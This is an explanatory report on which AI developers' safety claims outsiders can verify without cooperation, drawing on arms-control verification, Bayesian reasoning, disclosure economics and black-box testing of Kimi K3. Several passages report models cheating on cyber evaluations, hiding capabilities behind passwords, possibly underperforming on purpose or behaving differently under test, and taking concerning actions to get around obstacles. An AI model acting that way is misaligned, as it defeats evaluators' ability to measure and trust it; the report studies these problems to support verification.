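# What safety claims can be checked about an AI developer that refuses to cooperate

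## Safety claims, refusals and kinds of access

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about the models' safety in system cards (the reports that accompany a new model), risk reports and policies they call safety frameworks. Customers, investors and governments act on these claims, usually without any way to confirm them. Verification means finding out whether a specific claim or commitment is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation, which covers any measurement of a model or a company. Most auditing plans assume that the developer lets the auditors in. If it does not, outsiders have to work from what it cannot easily withhold: the product it sells, the buildings and electricity it uses, the chips it buys, the documents it must file by law and its former employees.

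### How developers make and sell a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that applies them to an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights by running the model on enormous amounts of text, comparing each output with the desired one and adjusting the weights slightly each time to reduce the error. Later rounds of training shape how the model answers people, including which requests it refuses. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to test the model to learn what it does. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also says that many properties of these models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them.

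Anyone who has a model's weights, which in practice are a large file, can run, study and alter the model. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online on July 27, 2026, are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Other developers keep the weights secret and sell access through an API, an interface that lets paying customers send requests to a model running on the developer's servers. Customers receive only the answer, subject to any filters the developer has put around the model.

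Two units recur in this report. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number used in training measures the size of a training run. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and lets analysts add up chips of different makes. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

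### Five kinds of claim

The claim "this model is safe" is not specific enough to check. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in an essay summarized by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), argued that safety is not a property of a model. They compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use. Traditional safety engineers would partly agree with Narayanan and Kapoor. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that these engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speeds and weather, whereas work on frontier AI looks at general models before anyone has fixed a use.

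True findings about parts of a system or company do not show that the whole is safe. Brundage and colleagues give two examples. A model may refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but help with it inside software that chains many steps together. A company may guard its API well but its weights badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the API's protections. An outsider therefore has to break "safe" into narrower claims, and five kinds matter because the evidence for each comes from a different source.

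A **behaviour claim** concerns how a model responds to given inputs, for instance that it refuses to help with hacking. A **capability claim** concerns what a model can or cannot do when someone tries hard to get it to succeed. Evidence that a model refuses or attempts a task doesn't show whether it could complete it. Both kinds of claim came up in a July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations, which would refute any claim that it refuses them. But the attempts mostly failed. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten tries, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

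Developers' most reassuring capability claims are that a model lacks some dangerous capability. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* states that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement". OpenAI itself sets the threshold for High.

A **disposition claim** concerns what a model aims at across all situations, including untested ones. One example is the claim that a model is aligned, meaning roughly that it acts in line with human intentions and values. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model "appears to be the best-aligned model that we have released to date", but conceded that it sometimes takes concerning actions to get around obstacles. Nate Soares of the research institute MIRI, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Mythos*, objected that Anthropic had only trained away the visible warning signs, and the two sides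 could disagree about this even if both accepted every test result.

A **conduct claim** concerns what the developer did: whether it ran the tests it promised, secured its weights or limited use of a model inside the company. Fortune (2026) describes a February 2026 dispute over such a claim. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deceptive or sabotaging behaviour for models with high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog, said that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed that threshold and that OpenAI appeared to have released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Sending prompts to the model would not have settled the dispute, which depended on what the framework required and what people at the company had done.

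A **compute claim** concerns the chips, data centers or amount of calculation a developer used. Such a claim can be accurate but misleading. The Chinese company DeepSeek stated that it trained its V3 model with 2,788,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. A GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour, so 2,000 chips would need about 58 days. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the total comes to $5.576 million, which made V3 look very cheap. In testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen pointed out that this figure covered only the final, successful run. It left out hundreds of earlier experiments, the later fine-tuning and the computing needed to serve users.

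Developers rarely separate these kinds of claims. In its system card for the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research as low because the model remains well below the company's human researchers, and reports that outside testing by the evaluator METR agreed. In the next sentence, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low", because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. METR's agreement, as Anthropic describes it, concerns research ability, but a hurried reader could easily take it as an endorsement of both ratings.

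### Four ways of refusing

Even cooperative developers set conditions. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. The institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of GPT-5 as well as the launch candidates, and that the best access on offer included versions without filters or without training to refuse. After release, assessors could freely publish tests they ran independently on the deployed model, but OpenAI describes a confidentiality and accuracy review before publication for more detailed work that it supports. An audit of a few weeks or months may well miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues think that ruling it out would take continuous verification, unannounced inspections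 and hardware checks, which are not yet feasible.

A refusing developer offers none of this, but what remains for outsiders depends on how it refuses. Four cases cover most of the ground.

*The API-only developer* sells access to its model but admits no auditors. Outsiders can test the model as customers for as long as their accounts stay open. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, notes that companies can restrict accounts and block certain requests. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a hosted model, though nothing suggests that Moonshot turned auditors away. They published their results four days before the weights were released, and could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had examined the closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot arrange.

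*The silent publisher* puts its weights online and answers no questions. Testers can run the model themselves, as UK AISI did with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but they cannot learn from the weights how the model was trained, including which chips the developer used. The think tank CFR observes that DeepSeek named its training chips in the V3 paper but not in the V4 report.

*The internal-only developer* keeps its best model for its own staff. Outsiders have no product to test, and they may learn little about the best model from results on the company's weaker public ones. Evaluators worry about this case more than they used to. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," said Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluator Apollo Research, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

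*The shielded developer* works in a state that does not allow foreign inspection. In Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), a US official alleged that DeepSeek had trained a forthcoming model on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at a data center in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government got this information. Outsiders can still estimate some of the computing capacity in such places. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data center in the same region had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, but this estimate does not show which models run there.

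One company can fit several cases. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, says nothing about its chips and is out of reach of American inspectors, so whether it "refuses" depends on which claim someone wants to check.

### What each level of access permits

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

- **Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs, and nothing more.
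- **Grey-box access** adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words.
- **White-box access** opens the weights and internal activity to inspection and change. Testers can calculate which alterations to an input would push the model towards a failure, where a black-box tester mostly has to search by trial and error. They can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, to see whether a suppressed ability returns.
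- **Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the developer built and used the model: code, training data, documents, internal test results.

Outside-the-box and white-box access are separate kinds of access, not successive levels, despite the order of the list. Someone who has all of a model's weights but no documents can examine its internals but cannot review the training data or the developer's methods. The silent publisher leaves outsiders in this position. An API-only developer gives them black-box access, sometimes with limited grey-box access. Outsiders have no access to an internal-only developer's best model, and they have access only to what a shielded developer chooses to release abroad.

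Under a compromise that Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, testers can run any procedure they like on the model through a special interface but cannot copy the weights. This requires the developer's help, so it is not possible if the developer refuses.

Researchers disagree about how much black-box testing can show. Casper and colleagues think it is too weak for a rigorous audit. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, partly because nobody can dispute that the evidence comes from the system itself. They concede that black-box testing cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer follows good practice. It therefore cannot check most conduct claims.

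### Whose consent each method needs

A checker can use either access to the model or the physical and financial traces of AI development. The literature on these traces comes from arms control. Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for catching a state that breaks an AI agreement by hiding data centers or training runs, and sort them by whose permission the checker needs.

| Class | Methods | Consent needed | Ways to evade them |
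|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | None from the suspected state | Underground sites, shell companies, older chips |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers | The suspected state's government | Concealed hardware, doctored logs, work moved to an unregistered organization |
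| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, automatic reporting by chips | Chip makers, and the states that host them | Altered firmware, faked locations |

Arms control treaties used the term "national technical means" long before anyone proposed it for AI agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses it for satellite imagery, signals collection and other remote sensing. It also borrows a promise from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty that each party will not interfere with the other's national technical means. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly to include whistleblowers and bank records.

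The table does not include the developer's consent, because the scheme treats the state as the suspect. Without a company's consent, outsiders get no grey-box, white-box or outside-the-box access unless the company publishes the material, someone leaks it or a court orders its disclosure. A government that agrees to inspections can make its companies admit the inspectors, so a developer can keep refusing only while its government allows it. The shielded developer is the hard case because both the developer and its government refuse.

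Chip makers are a promising third party to ask because there are few of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and that the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Consent from a handful of companies would cover nearly every new AI chip, but not the millions already sold, which lack built-in tracking or reporting.

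### Who does the checking

Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom a company hires, from third-party auditors, whom it does not. A developer that refuses to cooperate hires no auditors, so only third parties are left, and their powers differ widely.

States have the most access. They can use satellites and spies, read customs records and, on their own territory, compel testimony and documents. But they also keep evidence secret, so others may be unable to check their claims. The official who accused DeepSeek of using banned chips gave the public no way to test the accusation, and other governments might reasonably decline to rely on it.

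Independent evaluators know best how to test a model, but when a developer refuses to cooperate, they have only a customer's rights and their own budgets. One evaluator told Axios that a serious test of hacking ability would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Journalists and watchdogs can receive leaks and compare a company's promises with its published record, as the Midas Project did, but they cannot force anyone to answer their questions.

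Rivals hold evidence that nobody else has, including the logs of their own services. According to CFR, the leading US labs have accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, of illicit distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. The labs may well be right, but they compete with the firms they accuse, and they hold the logs that would prove the charge.

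## What outside evidence can prove, and what a refusal proves

Most reassuring claims by developers are universal or negative, such as "the model never helps with a certain crime", "nobody has copied the weights", or "no banned chips were used in training". One counterexample refutes such a claim, but no finite number of clean results proves it, because the next prompt or building checked could be the exception. Evidence can also support a claim, which means making it more probable without settling it. Most of what outsiders can learn about a refusing developer is support, so they need to know how strong it is.

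### Refutation and proof of absence

Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten tries at the simulated network attack, which disproves any claim that the model cannot carry one out. If all ten tries had failed, a success rate as high as 26% would still have been consistent with the result, by the usual statistical standard explained below. A single counterexample can also disprove a claim about conduct or compute, such as one skipped test when the developer says it ran every test it promised, or one banned chip in the racks when it says it used none.

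A developer can make a claim harder to refute by softening it. A single counterexample doesn't refute "the model rarely does this", so checking it requires counting failures over many tries. The claim that a model is aligned is hard to refute for a different reason, which is that a harmful act might come from a mistaken belief or a lack of skill rather than from the model's goals. A comparative claim such as Anthropic's "best-aligned model" is consistent even with the concerning actions the company itself reports. Testing a model's behaviour therefore cannot prove a claim about its disposition, and can refute one only with difficulty.

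To prove that something is absent, inspectors must be able to search everywhere it could be. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues, against other scholars, that inspections could in principle have proved that Iraq had no weapons programs before the 2003 war. Inspectors could have watched every possible facility in the country continuously, at a small cost compared with the war, and the Iraq Survey Group managed a sufficient search after the invasion, according to the paper. But a country has a limited number of buildings, whereas a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so even unlimited access to its answers would not prove that a behaviour is absent.

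Working verification systems are usually designed to meet a lower standard than proof. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, tries to detect the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material while there is still time to respond. A few missing grams don't matter much by that standard, as long as inspectors would catch a violation large enough to be dangerous.

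### How much a failed search should reassure

Suppose investigators look for a hidden data center and find nothing. The more likely they were to find it if it existed, the more their suspicion should fall, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a suspicion of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

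odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is true, divided by its probability if the suspicion is false. Suppose the search had a 90% chance of finding the site. It would then find nothing 10% of the time if the site exists and every time if it doesn't, assuming the searchers never mistake a warehouse for a data center. The ratio is 0.1, which lowers the odds from 1:9 to 1:90 and the probability of the suspicion from 10% to about 1%.

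With only a 30% chance of detection, the ratio is 0.7 and the suspicion falls only to about 7%. Real detection rates vary with the site and the sensor, and repeating a weak search helps only if the repeats don't miss the same things. The result also depends on the initial suspicion. A government that began at 50% would still be at 9% after the better search, so two governments can read the same satellite images correctly and disagree about what to do.

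A weak search combined with a strong initial suspicion can lead to a false conclusion, as it did with Iraq. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. According to Coe and Vaynman, the agencies relied almost entirely on presumption, and the lack of direct evidence did not surprise them because Iraq had been so good at concealment. They were right that a search that would probably miss a weapons program cannot show that none exists. But their conclusion then rested entirely on their earlier suspicion, which was wrong, since Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996.

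Bayes' rule does not determine how much remaining doubt to accept. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over on-site inspections for a complete test ban. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

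### What a clean run of tests proves

If a model passes all n of a large number of independent tests, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is the most that a clean record can prove. If the model fails each test with probability p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large, so a model with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reporting operations without a single death, and gave it for series of more than 30 patients.

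If a tester sends a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all, its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the volume of use to get the number of incidents. If people send the model 10 million such requests a day, it could still fail up to 10,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

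The figure of 10,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds in later calculations to be conservative can backfire. It recommends putting all the available information into a starting estimate and then updating it. The result depends on that starting estimate. A tester who begins by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect about 3,300 failures a day after the same 3,000 clean tests. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting point, puts more weight on rates near the two extremes and gives about 1,700. Neither starting point uses any knowledge about the model, and a developer that refuses to cooperate withholds knowledge of how the model was trained.

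The number of safety failures also depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure or only harmful help does. In the stress-testing study, the model GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers, while Gemma almost never did but failed to refuse in 14.14%.

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways a test that finds no failures can mislead. The test requests may differ in kind from those users send, or there may be too few of them. The rule of three addresses only the second problem. Three thousand polite questions reveal little about how a model responds to a determined attacker, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are not 3,000 independent trials. The assumption fails entirely if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

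Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, also found a way to learn more from each test when the only problem is having too few of them. A tester normally records whether a request produced a bad answer, but they estimated the probability that it would. This probability is often small but not zero, even for a request that the model nearly always refuses. They took the ten riskiest requests in a test set, fitted a line to how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests, and extended the line. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This is a big improvement on a pass mark alone, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety claim. Most of their experiments relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which is grey-box information. A tester without it can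 send each request many times and count the bad answers, at much greater expense.

Random testing cannot reliably find rarer failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. At 10 million uses a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens about ten times daily, but 3,000 random tests have only a 0.3% chance of catching it. Their method breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million chance can be split into six successive one-in-ten chances, and estimates each one's probability by steering the model's internal activity towards the failure. This requires white-box access, and so far they have tried it on very small models, where the rare event was the model choosing one particular word or word fragment.

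### Why silence might signal the worst

When outside evidence is weak, the refusal itself may look like the best evidence available, and economists have a precise argument for reading it that way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many, and cannot lie because the buyer can count them afterwards. If the label says "at least six apples", there must be exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, if there is no label, the buyer should assume that the box is empty.

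When there are several sellers, the best ones disclose first. Five AI developers might have safety scores of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 that customers can't see. While all five stay silent, customers treat each as average, a 60, so the two best gain by publishing proof of their scores. The average of the silent three is now 40, so the developer with 60 gains by publishing, and then the one with 40 does too. Customers can then infer that the developer still silent is the worst. Economists call this process unraveling. Grossman showed, more surprisingly, that it doesn't require competition, because a monopolist facing rational buyers will also disclose everything.

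Milgrom reached the same conclusion in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), using a "persuasion game" between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman may withhold data but may not misreport it. The buyer works out what each report implies about the salesman's motives and, in equilibrium, assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism." The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters.

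Applied to an AI developer, the argument has four premises: the developer knows whether its claim is true, it can prove the claim if it is true, proving it has no downside for the developer, and the audience knows all this and draws the inference. If all four held, refusing to let anyone check would be close to admitting that the claim is false.

### Where the premises fail

Developers often do not know whether a safety claim about their own model is true. They may never have checked, and nobody has a conclusive test for whether a model is aligned. *Certification Design with Common Values* cites a 1985 result by the economist Ronald Dye, which shows that if some sellers are uninformed, those with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

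A developer's silence about safety tests doesn't prove that its model is unsafe, because it may not have run them. Suppose 30% of developers have an unsafe model, and half of all developers, safe and unsafe alike, have run the tests that would reveal it. If only those with good results publish, silence raises the probability that a developer's model is unsafe from 30% to 46%. If only a tenth had run the tests, the probability would rise to just 32%. Developers can therefore benefit from not testing, and forced disclosure can strengthen that incentive. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, gives the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. For AI, the remedy would be to require developers to run the tests as well as publish the results.

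Only some claims can be proved. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor, which is too vague to verify. "We ran this test on this date and got this score" is like the diamond's weight if the developer kept proper records. "Our model is aligned" is closer to the doctor's boast. If a developer couldn't prove a claim even by cooperating fully, we learn nothing from its failure to prove it.

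Grossman suggests a warranty for goods whose quality is hard to prove. A car maker cannot easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers can infer lower quality when a seller offers less than full cover. Warranties work poorly for catastrophic risk because the payment would come after the harm and might well exceed everything the company owns.

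The buyer must also be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom admits that his model lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which no reader of a system card can do. When he limits the buyer to absorbing a few pieces of data, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. It is reasonable to read a developer's selected test results the same way.

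Disclosure can also hurt safe developers. Detailed evidence about a model can give away trade secrets, and evidence about how a company guards its weights can help someone steal them. Internal test records can end up in a lawsuit or a regulator's file, where a candid note about a small risk may look damaging. Dranove and Jin also list the fear of setting a precedent, since a seller that publishes good results this year may be expected to publish next year's too. In the example of the five developers, suppose publishing does as much harm as losing 25 points. The developers with 100 and 80 still publish. The one with 60 would now gain only 20 points over the silent average of 40, so it stays silent along with the two worst, and outsiders can conclude only that it is not among the best.

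Finally, audiences are less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which senders decided whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news because they expected that receivers would not fully infer bad news from silence, and on average they were right. Many receivers stayed too trusting unless they got repeated feedback, which buyers of AI systems rarely get about infrequent failures. Even when the audience is well informed, a whole industry may stay silent. Dranove and Jin note that every cigarette maker, including those with less harmful brands, was reluctant to disclose long-term harm because the news would have reduced demand for all brands.

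### Access that reassures also exposes

The security risk of a check grows with its quality. Coe and Vaynman modeled two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. Monitoring must be intrusive enough to catch cheating, or the monitoring state will not believe in the deal. It must also reveal little enough that the monitoring state is not tempted to use what it learns to attack or outbuild the other. If any monitoring intrusive enough to reassure one state would reveal too much for the other's safety, no deal is possible, even if both sincerely want one.

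Iraq had a reason to obstruct weapons inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide. Inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the security office that had once concealed the weapons programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office guarded him, at a time when the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some analysts suggested at the time that Iraq was protecting Saddam. The officials were wrong about the weapons, but Iraq did plan to restart the programs once sanctions ended.

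States have often avoided the dilemma by limiting only what they could observe without permission. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open yards, but not armies or aircraft. Limits on those would have required inspections, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Coe and Vaynman note that cyber weapons are harder to limit than warships, because a warship is large and has no civilian equivalent. A data center resembles a warship, while a model's weights and any goals it has are more like cyber weapons.

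Daley applies the argument to monitoring agreements on AI and adds that the problem gets worse as analysis improves, because better AI tools help inspectors both detect violations and infer secrets from the same records. For a company, the danger comes from rivals and thieves as well as foreign states. An auditor with full access to the weights could settle more questions than one who can only send prompts, but could also do far more damage by leaking the weights.

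### What a refusal is worth

Safe developers also have reasons to refuse an audit, so a refusal can be only weak evidence that a developer is unsafe. Suppose that 90% of unsafe developers refuse and 60% of safe ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. By Bayes' rule, an observer who initially saw a 30% chance that the developer was unsafe (odds of 3 to 7) should raise it to about 39% (odds of 4.5 to 7) after a refusal.

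Under the same assumptions, agreeing to the audit is stronger evidence than refusing it. Only 10% of unsafe developers would accept, compared with 40% of safe ones, so acceptance alone lowers the probability that a developer is unsafe from 30% to about 10%. These percentages are invented for the example. The next table keeps the refusal rate of unsafe developers at 90% and varies the rate for safe ones.

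| Safe developers that refuse | Suspicion after a refusal | Suspicion after an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4% |
| 10% | 79% | 5% |
| 60% | 39% | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 30% |

What an observer learns from a refusal depends largely on what the developer refused. Almost any company would refuse to hand its weights to a competitor, so that refusal is not evidence about safety. Refusal is much more suspicious when the request would do a safe developer little harm. The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles found such a request after years of failure. The first American proposal, inspections "anytime anywhere", alarmed both sides, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept it themselves. The later version, Coe and Vaynman report, gave inspectors access to only one production facility, where a sensor showed whether a departing missile was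 of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. A third party that reports only whether the developer complied could serve the same purpose for AI, if both sides trust it to be impartial and keep secrets.

A refusal proves more when the developer had promised to cooperate. Panda notes that under the International Atomic Energy Agency's system, failing to submit to the agreed checks is itself a violation, regardless of what the inspectors might have found. Likewise, a developer that publicly commits to outside audits and then turns the auditors away has broken its commitment, which directly refutes the conduct claim. Outsiders can still only estimate how likely its model is to be safe.

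## Testing a model through its public interface or published weights

A refusal to cooperate is only weak evidence, so outsiders learn more by testing the model itself. They can do this without an audit agreement if the developer sells access or publishes the weights.

### How to test a model by querying it

Testers begin by choosing tasks that match the claim. To check a claim that a model cannot write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), they need flawed software and an automatic way to tell whether an exploit worked. If a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is public, its answers may be in the model's training data, and the model could score well by recalling them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, therefore includes a private benchmark called PortBench. The model has to rewrite a program in another programming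 language, and CAISI runs hidden test cases on the result.

Testers can also miss behaviour by choosing the wrong tasks. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, and found that its answers in Chinese matched about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% for its answers in English. Someone who tested it only in English would have missed most of this behaviour.

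The next step is elicitation, getting the best performance the model can give. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques, such as giving the model a command line, asking it to break the task into parts, or collecting several answers and keeping the best. According to the institute, these can improve performance as much as training the model with five to twenty times more computation. Small details can also affect scores. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 5–10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommends for such problems. Careful testers also read the failed attempts and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a command in the wrong format.

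When testers then score the results, they have to check that the successes are real, because a model can pass a task without showing the skill being tested, for example by finding the answer in a file it was not supposed to open. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Finally, testers run the same tasks on other models, because a score of 32% means little alone. CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to combine many benchmarks into one number. The method gives each model a skill level and each task a difficulty level, and assumes the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead solves it about 91% of the time.

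### Why a failure sets only a lower bound

A genuine success on a hard task proves that a model has the capability, since it could not complete a long attack on a computer network by guessing. But a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with that prompt, those tools and that budget.

Testers usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may process on each task, and changing this limit alone can change the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* raised these limits and found that scores rose. Models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. The institute also measured the length of tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The longest tasks that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million.

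If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. A score that has levelled off is better evidence of a limit. On one health benchmark, for example, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Levelling off suggests that a larger budget would not help, but a better method might still raise the score.

*The Elicitation Game* tested such methods on models whose abilities the researchers already knew. They trained language models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. The paper reports that fine-tuning worked best and that showing the model a few worked examples did reasonably well. Fine-tuning requires either the weights or a developer that sells it as a service, so an ordinary API customer often can't use it.

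Even fine-tuning does not guarantee that a tester has found the most a model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating the human examples in the fine-tuning data. The model might also need more examples than the tester has. It could also fail on purpose, which is part of the question of what goals models have. How much a model's failure on a test should reassure outsiders therefore depends on how hard the testers tried.

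### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week later. They do not say who hosted the model, whether they paid as ordinary customers, or whether Moonshot knew about the testing. The assessment therefore shows what testers can learn from a hosted model, but it is not a confirmed example of testing without the developer's consent.

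The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. Scoring uses 16 milestones, from reaching the vulnerable code to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 achieved 32% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 achieved 24%, while The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the average for the leading US models at 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the top milestone, which the leading US models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. By the rule of three, zero successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. This bound applies only to the same setup, and better elicitation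 could produce a higher rate.

The second test was the simulated company network, which has about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into and steal data from. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes the 32 steps as checkpoints in a mostly sequential chain, from scouting the network to stealing data. Later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so Kimi K3, which reached step 17 on average, got less than halfway in difficulty. It completed the network in one of ten tries, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The strongest closed models had completed the network in six and seven tries out of ten.

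The success is also limited evidence about real attacks. The network had no defenders, did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, and was deliberately built with a route through it. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The test did not show whether it could breach a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

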